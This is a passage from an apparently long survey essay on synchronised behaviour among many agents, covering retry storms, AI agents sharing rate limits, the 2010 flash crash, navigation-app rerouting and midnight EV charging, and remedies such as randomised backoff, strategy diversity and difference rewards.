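When a service fails, its clients all notice at about the same time. If they all wait equally long before retrying, they also return together. Suppose 1,000 clients retry after exactly one second, and the server can either serve 100 clients per second or turn away 1,000. If it turns them all away, that takes the whole second, so it serves nobody and all 1,000 return a second later.

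Exponential backoff puts more time between these bursts but does not spread out the retries within each one. If each client instead retries at a random moment in the next 20 seconds, about 50 retries arrive per second, with a standard deviation of about 7. The server almost never receives more than 100 in a second, and nearly every client succeeds on its first retry. The random waits reduce the correlation between clients in Mori and Johnson's variance formula to zero.

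Google had a burst of this kind during an outage on 12 June 2025. According to its incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced, many copies of one program restarted together and created a "herd effect" on a database they all needed. The program lacked randomised exponential backoff, and one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover while Google limited how fast the copies started. The report gives the engineers' diagnosis, not a comparison of restarts with and without random waits, but the mechanism is simple enough that I find the diagnosis convincing.

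Random timing spreads requests out without reducing their number. The server in the example would still get 3,200 attempts per second, though more evenly spaced, so clients also have to retry less. After its outage, GitHub began to apply retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts (*The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, 2026). Jacobson notes that even exponential backoff can fail in theory if the number of users is unlimited, but considers it good enough in practice.

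### AI agents in running systems

As of December 2026, no operator seems to have published a measured case in which the choices of AI agents made a live service oscillate or kept it down. GitHub's outage resembles such a case only in its setting. Monthly commits, or saved code changes, had doubled since April to 2.9 billion, but GitHub does not say how many came from AI agents, and an ordinary bug caused the flood of token requests.

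Tests suggest that AI agents can overload a shared service by retrying at the same time. *HiveMind* (2026) describes agents built on language models that share a limit on how many requests they may send. When ten agents each retry on their own after hitting the limit, their retries arrive together and hit it again. In a test with 11 agents, 81.8% still failed when the number that could send requests at once was restricted. HiveMind therefore also handles the retries centrally, so that they go out one after another. *FailureAtlas* (2026) lists synchronised retries among the ways in which AI services fail, based on stress tests and a simulation of 100 requests that switch at once to a provider with a limit of 15 per minute. It recommends exponential backoff with random variation.

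At least one AI company already takes precautions against herding. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can schedule tasks for a set time, such as nine in the morning. Anthropic shifts the actual start times so that many agents don't call its servers at the same moment.

The servers that run AI agents can also get stuck in a bad state, which *Inside the Trap* (2026) connects with the older work on metastability. Each server temporarily stores the text it has already processed for each agent. If too many agents are active, it discards text it will soon need and has to process it again, so work piles up and the next agent's text is more likely to have been discarded too. This can happen even if the agents make no choices.

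The network fixes of the 1980s may not fully work for AI agents. Routers and TCP connections follow their software, so engineers could change their behaviour by installing a better rule. An AI agent might wait as instructed and then decide to try another provider. If many agents make the same decision, they move the overload to that provider, which a backoff rule for each provider would not prevent.

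## Herding observed in markets, traffic and electricity use

Traders, drivers and households have competing interests and choose their own programs, and trading firms keep theirs secret. Investigators therefore have to infer the causes of herding from prices, traffic counts or meter readings. The same pattern in these data may result from agents reacting to one another, from agents responding separately to one outside event, or from a badly designed rule.

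### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff at two US regulators, the SEC for shares and the CFTC for futures, spent almost five months reconstructing the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives 30 September 2010 as the release date of their findings. Their account centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the main steps, given here in Eastern time:

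| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | In a volatile market with few buy orders, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as prices fall rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders remain for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
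| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| 3:08 | The contract is back near its earlier price |

The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Kirilenko and colleagues' figures imply that about 5,900 contracts changed hands per minute on the three days before 6 May. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken well over two hours to finish. On 6 May it sold about 2,600 a minute.

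This rule treats high volume as a sign that the market can absorb more sales. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators' staff called "hot potato" trading. In one 14-second stretch just before the pause, they counted more than 27,000 contracts traded by fast trading programs, whose combined holdings rose by only about 200.

*Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) describes the loop with a simple equation:

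sales next minute ≈ 0.08 × (N × sales this minute + normal volume per minute)

Here N is the number of times traders pass the contracts on within the minute. If N is 5, sales settle at 1.7 times their level without any passing on. They grow without limit only if N exceeds 12.5. The paper calls the loop explosive at N = 1.1, but in this equation that value raises sales by less than 10%. N would have to be 10 for passing on alone to explain a fivefold increase in selling speed. N didn't need to be that high on 6 May, because the market was already unusually busy.

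The fall reached individual shares through arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded near $40, briefly sold for one cent. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, points out that the futures were already recovering by then. So the shares' last and most extreme moves can't simply have followed the futures price. Many came from sales of shares whose usual buyers had withdrawn, leaving almost no one to buy them.

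### Whether fast traders made it worse

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of every E-mini trade, including which account made it. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, and called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders. They called the rest, about 190 on a typical day, Market Makers.

The fast traders and Market Makers together never held more than about 6,000 contracts. During the fall, longer-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors bought, so the two groups could not have absorbed the difference. Other traders, many of them probably arbitrageurs, bought most of it.

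The researchers' conclusions from these records changed between versions of their paper. In 2011, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues wrote in *The Flash Crash* that High Frequency Traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. The version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2016 makes no causal claim. It reports that the relationship between these traders' holdings and the price stayed the same during the fall, while the relationship for Market Makers changed.

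An unchanging rule can destabilise a market, as it did the ARPANET, so the later result does not by itself show that the High Frequency Traders were blameless. On ordinary days, they tended to buy when the price had risen in the last few seconds and to sell when it had fallen. In a market with few buyers, the same habit could push a falling price down further. Shortly before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply at the same time. The data can't show how much of that drop their sales caused, because prices and holdings affected each other within the same second.

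### Other suspects

In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by *spoofing*, which means placing large orders that the trader intends to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing the next year, but his plea doesn't settle whether the spoofing caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same main title), examined the full record of orders, timed to the millisecond. Orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no relationship with later prices. They think it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash, and find that the mutual fund's sale in an already unsettled market is enough to explain it.

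Aldrich and colleagues also found a delay that the official account had missed. At about the time the crash began, public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund began arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the prices they saw, in which case the delay would have been central to the crash. Or the delay may only have been a result of the frantic trading. The timing does little to separate these explanations, because the exchange's five-second pause came at nearly the same moment as the change in labelling. The researchers leave the question open.

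Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash*, blame the crash on broken links between exchanges, though they call their evidence "suggestive". Normally, arbitrageurs keep prices aligned, so a seller on one exchange can in effect reach buyers on all of them. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices diverged just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to fall. The mutual fund company kept selling futures for less than the equivalent shares would have fetched, at an estimated cost of $99 million to $230 million.

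The role of the big sale is also disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the program waited for buyers to come to it and sold most of the contracts after the low. The official figures fit the second claim, since about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold at 2:45. Against the first claim, Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the company's trading data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

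Comparing the 2010 crash with others narrows the possible explanations a little. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how far prices should have fallen in five crashes, given the amounts sold. The temporary fall in 2010 was larger than predicted, which they take as a sign that selling quickly pushes prices down further. Amplification by other traders would also make the fall larger than predicted.

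*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) tries to measure that amplification directly by estimating a *branching ratio*, the average number of further price changes that each price change sets off. At a ratio of 0.7, one change caused by outside news leads to 3.3 changes in total, and at 0.95 it leads to 20. The estimated ratio rose during the flash crash but not during another steep fall that spring. This is the best evidence that traders were reacting to one another on 6 May, though the statistical model behind it can misclassify a burst of outside news as a chain reaction.

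The cause of the crash is hard to establish because nobody can rerun the afternoon without the big sale, the spoofing or the late data, and the trading firms have not published their programs. If the crash needed both a large sale and a shortage of buyers, removing either would have prevented it, so two investigators could each correctly name a different cause. Aldrich and colleagues compare the day with 9 August 2011, when the market was also under stress and the futures exchange handled a record number of messages. The price followed a similar path that afternoon, but without the sudden collapse. Stress and heavy message traffic are therefore not enough to cause a crash, but the two days differed in too many ways to show what else was needed.

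### Price spikes that last a second

Small crashes are so common that researchers can study them in bulk. In 2013, Neil Johnson, who later ran the experiments on capacity and "tribes" described above, and his colleagues published a count of them. They counted every case in which a share price moved in the same direction at least ten times within 1.5 seconds, by more than 0.8% in total. Gizmodo's *A new digital world is emerging that's too fast for us* gives the total as 18,520 between January 2006 and February 2011.

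Johnson and colleagues found that these events were much more frequent at durations too short for a person to react. They argue that this is because only machines can trade at that speed, and only a few strategies are simple enough to run so fast. Many programs therefore use the same strategy and move together, like agents with short memories in the minority game.

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, had disputed an earlier version of this argument. They studied 5,140 events from four volatile months and traced 68% of them to *intermarket sweep orders*. These let a trader take every offer on one exchange, down to very bad prices, even if other exchanges have better offers. US rules required the trader to send orders only for the best displayed price on each of the other exchanges, not for the offers behind it. On 7 October 2008, for example, 58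 trades cut the price of Goldman Sachs shares by 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds, and all but the first were marked as sweep orders. The price then returned to its previous level.

If Golub and colleagues are right, most of these events happen when a single trader sends one large order and a flaw in the rules lets it go through at absurd prices, so they don't involve herding.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) reached a similar view in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, using 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In 57% of the falls and 60% of the rises, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%. The average event was a move of about 1.4% or 1.5%, so other causes may have contributed. In 40% of falls and 45% of rises, one order alone met the 0.8% threshold. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, a serious limitation for events this short.

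Braun and colleagues also give an example that looks like a response to common news. At 10:35:01 on 10 December 2008, eight sudden falls in energy stocks occurred within one second on several exchanges.

More recent data suggest that a shortage of orders causes these events. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 events among 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began, and the largest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. If a chain of programs had been selling to one another, large jumps should have come with heavy trading. Henrichs and colleagues think that traders cancel their orders, leaving gaps between the remaining prices, and that an ordinary order then makes the price jump across one of these gaps.

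I find this more convincing than the machine-crowd explanation for most of the spikes, but it does not rule out herding. Many programs might cancel their orders at once because they all react to the same signal, and trade records would show only the resulting gap. Henrichs and colleagues did not have full order records and don't exclude other mechanisms. Their 2021 count also includes one clear case in which traders' actions reinforced one another, though over days rather than milliseconds. A third of that year's events came on 28 January, nearly all in American Airlines shares, during a *short squeeze*, in which rising prices force traders who had bet on a fall to buy.

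### Warnings about AI traders

Financial regulators worry that AI will make such episodes more common. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, listed AI-driven market correlations as a risk. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using AI might take similar positions and act alike under stress, amplifying shocks. The Board's October 2025 report was mainly about how authorities could monitor such risks, which many had only begun to do.

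These warnings are based on reasoning, not on observations of AI traders herding in a real market. The direct evidence comes from experiments such as the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, where misleading comments shown to every trader drove prices away from the true value. Detecting the same effect in a real market would require records that regulators do not normally have. Even the account-level data used by Kirilenko and colleagues could not show whether two accounts relied on the same model.

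### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation apps send drivers onto small roads. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 residential streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were directing traffic for the George Washington Bridge through them. But the town's complaint does not show how total travel time changed, and it may have fallen.

Suppose 1,000 commuters use a main road, where the trip takes 20 minutes, and 100 residents use a side street, where it takes 14. Each car that leaves the main road shortens that trip by 0.6 seconds, and each car that joins the side street lengthens that trip by 1.2 seconds. If an app diverts commuters until the two times are equal, 200 of them switch and everyone takes 18 minutes. Each resident's trip takes 4 minutes longer, but the total travel time for all drivers falls from 21,400 minutes to 19,800. If each extra car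 added more than 6 seconds to the side-street trip, which is plausible where cars queue at a stop sign, equalizing the times would increase the total.

Simulations can't show which case is more common, because their results depend on how the modeller sets those delays. In *Regrets in Routing Networks* (2019), Théophile Cabannes and colleagues modelled what happens as more drivers follow apps. Traffic moved steadily closer to equilibrium, but in a small example this eventually made the system less efficient, as in Pigou's example. Their model computes the state in which traffic settles, so it could not have shown oscillation even if real traffic does oscillate.

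All this concerns diversion, a lasting shift of traffic from one road to another. There seems to be no published measurement of app users swinging back and forth between two real roads. This is weak evidence that such swings don't happen, because ordinary traffic counts could easily miss them. In Huberman and Hogg's model, a swing that has just begun lasts two to four times as long as the information delay. If an app's traffic data were five minutes old, the swings would last 10 to 20 minutes, and an hourly count would not show them. To find them, a researcher would need counts every minute or two on both roads, along with the app's recommendations. App companies hold most of that data.

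Real drivers reach a junction at different times and many ignore their navigation app, so any swings are probably smaller than among the AI drivers studied by Ezaki and colleagues. When a motorway is blocked, though, thousands of drivers get the same advice at once. If they rushed to the nearest exit, they would be responding to a common shock. They would be reacting to one another only if the resulting queue on the side road led the next drivers back to the motorway.

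### Cheap electricity at midnight

Electricity companies often charge less at night to move demand away from the early evening, and electric cars can start charging automatically when the price drops. If a thousand cars each need two hours on a 7-kilowatt charger, and their owners plug them in at random times over six hours, about 333 charge at once and draw 2.3 megawatts. If all the cars start charging when a cheaper rate begins at midnight, they draw 7 megawatts, three times as much, although each car uses the same amount of electricity as before.

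The EV Project, a large US study of home electric-car charging in the early 2010s, recorded a sharp jump in demand in San Francisco at midnight, when the cheap rate began. In Nashville, which had no such rate, demand rose gradually through the evening as people came home. The two cities differ in other ways, but it is hard to explain a jump at the exact minute the price changes by anything except the price.

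A field experiment in Calgary by Megan Bailey, David Brown and colleagues gives stronger evidence, because it compared how drivers charged their cars under different schemes. Drivers who were rewarded for charging at off-peak times moved their charging to the night, but so many started together that they created new and larger peaks. These peaks matter most for local equipment, such as the transformer that serves a few streets, which can overload even when the national grid has power to spare. Having a central system schedule the charging avoided the problem.

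The cause of the jump in charging demand is much clearer than that of the flash crash, because the jump recurs every night and researchers can compare prices, cities and groups of drivers. It is also a different kind of instability. Each car responds to the same fixed timetable, not to other cars, and would do so even if it were alone on the street. The flaw is in the tariff, which gives every charger the same best time to start.

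A fixed timetable of electricity prices can produce a sudden peak in demand but not an oscillation, because the cheap period stays the same however many cars charge during it. If the price followed demand and chargers were set to use the cheapest half-hour, charging could swing from one half-hour to another, as the programs did between the two servers.

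## Remedies that change how agents decide

When many programs chase the same cheap half-hour or idle server, they all make the same mistake because they apply the same rule to the same information. A designer who controls the programs can change the rule. *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) proposes a way to do this. Its agents choose both a resource and a strategy for using information, and more agents adopt the strategies that earn more.

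### Letting successful strategies spread

Youssefmir and Huberman restate the mechanism with strategies that differ only in the age of the news they use. An agent with strategy s acts on the state of the system τₛ time units ago. If pₛ is the share of agents who follow strategy s, the share f on resource 1 changes as

df/dt = −α [f(t) − Σ pₛ·ρ(f(t − τₛ))]

This is the earlier delay equation with an average over several delays in place of one. Agents also reconsider their strategies, at a separate rate γ:

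dpₛ/dt = −γ [pₛ − ηₛ]

Here ηₛ is the fraction of all payoffs that followers of s receive. If 1% of agents follow a strategy and earn 20% more than average, they receive 1.2% of the payoffs, so the fraction of agents following the strategy moves from 1% towards 1.2%. When γ is 1, this fraction grows by about 20% per unit of time for as long as the advantage lasts. Agents don't have to know which strategy is best. They might copy a few others who are doing well, or keep records of what has worked. But a strategy with no followers receives no payoffs and so can't gain followers, which means each strategy needs a few at the start.

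The published example uses the payoffs from the earlier worked example, with σ = 0.25 and both α and γ equal to 1. There are 100 strategies, with delays spread evenly from 5 to 45, and 99% of the agents start with a delay of 5. Because this delay is almost nine times the critical delay of 0.57, the group swings chaotically at first. It then settles at its resting point, even though every agent still acts on delayed information.

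A mix of delays helps because agents then respond to different moments of the same swing. While some are leaving a resource that was crowded 5 time units ago, others are joining it because it was empty 20 time units ago, and their moves partly cancel. The rewards also favour this variety, because agents who share the most common delay crowd onto the same resource, leaving more room and higher rewards for agents who move at other times.

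The stability equation shows how strong the effect is. For several delays it becomes

λ + α + αb·Σ pₛe^(−λτₛ) = 0

With a single delay, the sum has magnitude 1 for any steady oscillation, so the full response b = 3.41 drives the oscillation. If the agents were instead spread evenly over the 100 delays, the least stable oscillation would have a period of about 52 time units, and the sum for it would have magnitude 0.26. The effective response would fall to 0.90, just under the value of about 1 needed to sustain the oscillation.

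*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* also establishes the minimum diversity a system needs, which depends on b and on the available delays. In this example, delays spread evenly from 5 upward have to reach about 40 before the group is stable. Agents with current information can replace much of that spread. If they make up more than (b − 1)/2b of the group, which is 35% here, the group is stable however old the others' information is.

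### Why the cure leaves bursts of instability

The equations describe an infinitely large population. When Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 agents with the same 100 strategies, keeping at least five agents on each strategy, the group settled near its resting point, but bursts of large swings repeatedly broke out.

The bursts occur because the mechanism succeeds in steadying the group. Once the group is steady, old information is as useful as new, so every strategy earns the same and the rewards no longer favour any of them. Many different mixes of strategies are compatible with a steady group. As agents keep switching, the mix drifts at random among them until it enters a region where the group is unstable. The swings then return, some strategies earn more than others again, and the rewards push the mix back.

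Youssefmir and Huberman followed this drift in a simpler simulation with 2,000 agents and three strategies, which had delays of 0, 3 and 5. They included the zero delay to guarantee that some mixes would be stable. They plotted the mix before, during and after one burst. It moved without direction through the stable region, crossed the boundary just as the burst began, and then returned.

At a strategy-switching rate of γ = 0.2, bursts in this version were frequent but short, and at γ = 0.01 they were rarer but took longer to fade. Bursts are rarer at the lower rate because random drift is slower. With 2,000 agents, a strategy that half of them follow typically gains or loses 10 percentage points in about 200 time units when γ is 0.2, but in about 4,000 when γ is 0.01. Slower switching also delays the recovery from a burst.

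Adding agents slows the drift only a little. The time the mix takes to drift a given distance grows in proportion to the population, so it takes only two and a half times as long with 5,000 agents as with 2,000.

Stopping all switching once the group is calm would prevent the drift, but a frozen mix might not be stable after the payoffs change. Agents could instead occasionally pick a strategy at random, which pulls the mix towards equal use of all strategies. Youssefmir and Huberman show that this causes more bursts if the equal mix is unstable. With delays of 0, 3 and 5 the equal mix is stable, so random picks should make bursts rarer there. For this remedy, the designer therefore has to choose a set of strategies whose equal mix is stable.

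### Differences that agents keep

Agents can also have fixed differences that rewards do not change. Thomas and Sycara (1998), in *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*, compared a version in which each agent had its own preferences among the resources with one in which each had its own cost of switching.

For a very large population, they proved that varied preferences move the resting point away from that of the unbiased system, so the result is always less than optimal. The loss can be small. In the σ = 0.25 example, bell-shaped preferences with a standard deviation of about 1 payoff unit have the same effect as raising σ to 0.75. This prevents oscillation at every delay and lowers the average payoff at rest only from 6.23 to 6.16.

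Varied switching costs leave the resting point unchanged, since no agent has a reason to move between equally good resources. When a small imbalance appears, only the agents with the lowest costs move, so the group reacts less strongly. Thomas and Sycara proved that a very large population with such costs always converges. In simulations, payoffs were close to the best possible, but only under certain conditions. Their paper *Heterogeneity, Root-finding, and Decentralization* extends the idea to agents that respond differently to the same payoff signals. Without communicating, these agents produced results comparable to those of two centralised algorithms.

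The results differ when agents can change their preferences. In Youssefmir and Huberman's simulation, 5,000 agents chose among 20 preferences, and every agent had a delay of 10. Their equations predict that such a group settles where the two resources give equal payoffs, which avoids the loss that Thomas and Sycara found. But the simulated group had bursts, as it did when delays varied.

The minority game also becomes more stable when its agents start out different. Wong, Lim and Gao, in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, gave each agent's strategies random starting scores and found less of the self-defeating behaviour. In the standard game, all strategies start with equal scores, so a single point can push most agents towards the same side. With random starting scores, a point changes the choice only of agents whose strategies were nearly tied.

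Mixing models is the obvious way to add variety among agents built on language models. Chong and colleagues tried this in their 11-agent groups, where private random numbers had failed to restore the better model's advantage. With Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, the variance of the vote was 2.59 times the coin-flip level. It fell to 1.60 times that level with six Pro agents and five Flash-Lite agents, and to 0.97 times with three Pro agents.

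Most of this improvement came from having fewer Pro agents, not from diversity itself, and groups with no Pro agents scored 1.00. Only the Pro agents tended to move together, so replacing one with a Flash-Lite agent removed correlated pairs. Eleven Pro agents form 110 ordered pairs, while six form only 30. Mixing two models that each herd might work much less well, particularly if both respond to the same cue. The results also come from only two or three runs per mixture.

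### Rewarding agents for their effect on the group

Diversity makes a group steadier, but each agent still pursues its own payoff, so the group can settle into a wasteful equilibrium like the one on Pigou's roads. Reward design addresses that waste. In the late 1990s, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center studied it under the name COIN, for "collective intelligence". *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) describes it as an inverse problem, in which a designer starts with the desired result and has to find rewards that produce it. Most sciences instead start with the rules a group's members follow and work out what the group will do.

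The group's main answer was the *difference reward*, which is the performance of the whole group minus what it would be without the agent's contribution:

Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i)

The "wonderful life utility" compares G, any measure of group performance, with its value in a world where the agent never existed. Wolpert's team named it after Frank Capra's film because of this comparison.

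Suppose ten people can go to a small bar. If x of them go, each visitor gets 6 − x units of enjoyment, and anyone who stays at home gets 0. G is the total enjoyment. The table shows what a visitor would receive under three kinds of reward.

| Visitors | Selfish reward (own enjoyment) | Team reward (total enjoyment) | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
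| 4 | 2 | 8 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

With selfish rewards, people keep coming until there are at least five visitors, and their total enjoyment is then 5 units or less. With the difference reward, they stop at three, where the total is 9. A fourth visitor would enjoy 2 units but take 1 from each of the other three, so the difference reward for coming would be −1.

The team reward, which gives everyone the group's total, also peaks at three visitors. But each person's reward depends on what all the others do. If one person stays at home for the first time and another happens to come, the total doesn't change, and neither learns anything. The difference reward subtracts most of the effect of other people's choices, so each person can see the effect of their own.

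Wolpert's team calls both rewards *factored*, meaning that an agent can raise its own reward only by a change that also raises G. For the difference reward, this follows from the definition, since the second term doesn't depend on what the agent does. G then serves as Rosenthal's potential, so agents who improve their rewards one at a time must eventually stop at a point where no single change would help the group, though that point may not be the best one overall.

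### Results in the bar problem

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) tested the three rewards on a larger version of El Farol. Each week, each of 168 agents picked one of seven nights to attend. A night with x visitors was worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group. This value is highest at six visitors, so the bar could comfortably hold 42 visitors a week, a quarter of the number of agents. Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for each night, updated it after each visit, and was more likely to pick nights with higher estimates.

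In a typical example, the group's total at week 2,000 was 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with team rewards and 3.25 with selfish rewards, which split each night's value equally among its visitors. The highest possible total is about 13.2. Team rewards eventually led to the best result, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as difference rewards. When only one night of the week had any value, team rewards took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as difference rewards. Results with selfish rewards got worse over time.

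The best arrangement put six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Those 132 had a worthless evening every week, and any of them would have enjoyed another night far more. They stayed because a seventh visitor would lower the total on a good night by about 0.03, whereas one more agent on the crowded night would barely lower the total there. This arrangement works very well for programs that have no interests of their own, but people would not accept it.

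Wolpert and Tumer later refined the comparison in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the agent's choice with an average choice instead of removing the agent. With 60 agents who attended between one and six nights a week, this version performed well for every number of nights. Removing the agent worked slightly less well as the number of nights grew, and the team reward did much worse.

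### What the designer must know and control

To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a measure of group performance and a way to estimate what it would be without a given agent. In the bar problem, removing an agent changes only the value of the night it attended, so the agent needs only that night's attendance and the formula for the night's value. The refined version needs the attendance on all seven nights.

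The designer must also be free to set the rewards. Wolpert and Tumer assume this, writing that "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal". The assumption is fair for a company's own programs, but not for agents that belong to different users, who want short waits for themselves. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes a related point with Pigou's roads. Selfish learners who all take the variable road have solved their problem correctly, so removing the waste requires a change in their payoffs, not a better learning algorithm.

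Difference rewards can make oscillation more likely. On the two servers, the even split is already the best outcome. Removing one program from a server with n programs shortens the sum of all waits by 2n − 1 milliseconds, while the program's own wait is n. A program that learns from difference rewards therefore reacts to crowding about twice as strongly as a selfish one. If 100 such programs update together by multiplicative weights, they start to oscillate when the learning rate ε exceeds about 0.02, compared with 0.039 for selfish programs. A designer who knows this can undo the effect by halving the rewards.

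### Tests with self-driving cars

Researchers still build on these rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they can be combined with potential-based shaping, a common way to speed up learning, without changing the equilibria. Recent tests apply the same idea to cars that learn their routes in traffic simulators.

*Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 drivers choosing between two routes. Travel times were lowest when everyone took the shorter route, even though it ended at a yield sign, and this was also the equilibrium. After the drivers had settled into it, ten of them switched to self-driving cars that had to learn from scratch. When these cars learned only from their own travel time, they failed to return to the equilibrium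 with any of three learning algorithms.

The researchers then added a term to each car's reward for its effect on the others, which they measured by rerunning the simulation without that car. Average trip times fell from 62–66 seconds to 57–60 for the self-driving cars, and from 62–70 seconds to 51–52 for the human drivers, whose routes stayed fixed. The selfish and social goals led to the same equilibrium here, so the added term helped the cars find it but was not tested on a conflict between the two goals.

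In a model of the town of Saint-Arnoult, where the two goals do conflict, the benefit almost disappeared. With 10 self-driving cars among 111 travellers, total travel time fell by 0.02%, from 27,494 seconds to 27,489, which is well within the variation between runs. Six of the ten cars had shorter trips, but a single car accounted for nearly all of the group's saving. When the reward counted only effects on other self-driving cars, four of the ten had shorter trips and total travel time rose by a second. Training was short and there were few self-driving cars, so the test doesn't rule out a larger benefit.

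Larger shares of self-driving cars seem to leave more room for improvement. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulated traffic in Ingolstadt with selfish self-driving cars making up 40% of vehicles. These cars lengthened other vehicles' trips by 1.7%. Including their effect on others in their reward reduced this to 1.1%.

Computing the extra reward takes many simulations. In the two-route test, ten cars can combine their choices in 1,024 ways, and covering them all takes 10,240 additional simulations. To reduce the computation, the Ingolstadt study calculates the effect only for the cars whose choices matter most. A real city could not rerun a morning's traffic with one car removed, so its operators would have to rely on a simulator's estimate.

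### Reacting more slowly

The simplest change is to have agents reconsider their choices less often. In the delay model, this lets them act on older information without causing instability. However, they also adapt more slowly when conditions really change.

Suppose the 100 programs on two servers that misjudge each wait by 10 milliseconds always have information about the servers that is 3 seconds old. If server A fails, the programs on it start to leave 3 seconds later, each at its next decision.

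| Average time between decisions | Oldest news without oscillation | Half have left A after | 90% have left A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3 seconds | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 10 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 6.4 seconds | 17 seconds | 49 seconds |

Programs that decide every second leave a dead server quickly, but they oscillate in normal operation. At 10 seconds the group is only just stable. At 20 seconds it is comfortably stable, but some programs stay on a dead server for most of a minute. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often servers fail and how much harm a lost request does. A designer can avoid much of the conflict by making programs react slowly to differences in load and quickly to an outright failure. Agents can also decide as often as before but respond less strongly, which is how the revised ARPANET metric worked.

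Agents can also slow their reactions by staying with whatever worked last time. In *Global Order From a Minimal Local Resource Allocation Strategy*, Jacyno, Bullock and colleagues simulated consumers looking for free computing services. In some groups, consumers always searched at random. In others, each consumer first returned to the service that had last worked, and searched at random only if that service was busy or gone.

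When supply matched demand, the loyal consumers came close to the lowest possible cost, because most of them settled on services that nobody else was using. With two or three times as many consumers, they lost most of this advantage, since their preferred services were often taken. When one of 360 services was removed every second, loyal consumers still did better for most of the run, but their advantage shrank until the two groups did equally badly. This kind of habit copes with change fairly well because it ends as soon as it fails. However, a consumer whose old service kept working would not notice that a better one had opened.

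Someone also has to enforce slow reaction. If the other programs on the two servers wait 20 seconds between decisions, an imbalance lasts long enough for a faster program to exploit it, so each user gains by speeding up. One fast program does no harm, but in the delay model the whole group starts to oscillate again if about one program in six goes back to deciding every second.

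## Remedies that change what agents are told and the rules they face

A company that runs servers controls the load reports it publishes, the requests it accepts and the prices it charges, but it usually can't stop a customer's program from deciding faster than everyone else's. Road authorities, electricity regulators and stock exchanges are in a similar position.

### Choosing between two random servers

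Many systems send each job to the server last reported as least busy. Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, explains why this fails when reports are old. The rule works very well if only a few jobs arrive between reports, but if many arrive, they all go to the few servers that looked idle, while the others run out of work. Jobs do better if each one picks two servers at random and joins the one with the shorter reported queue.

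Suppose ten servers each finish one job per second, nine jobs arrive per second, and the last report showed queues of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 jobs. The table shows how many jobs are expected to arrive at the servers with the shortest and longest reported queues before the next report.

| Rule | Reports 5 seconds apart: shortest / longest | Reports 50 seconds apart: shortest / longest |
|---|---|---|
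| Shortest reported queue | 45 / 0 | 450 / 0 |
| Shorter of two random queues | 9 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Any server at random | 4.5 / 4.5 | 45 / 45 |
| Equalise queues by the next report | 9 / 0 | 49.5 / 40.5 |

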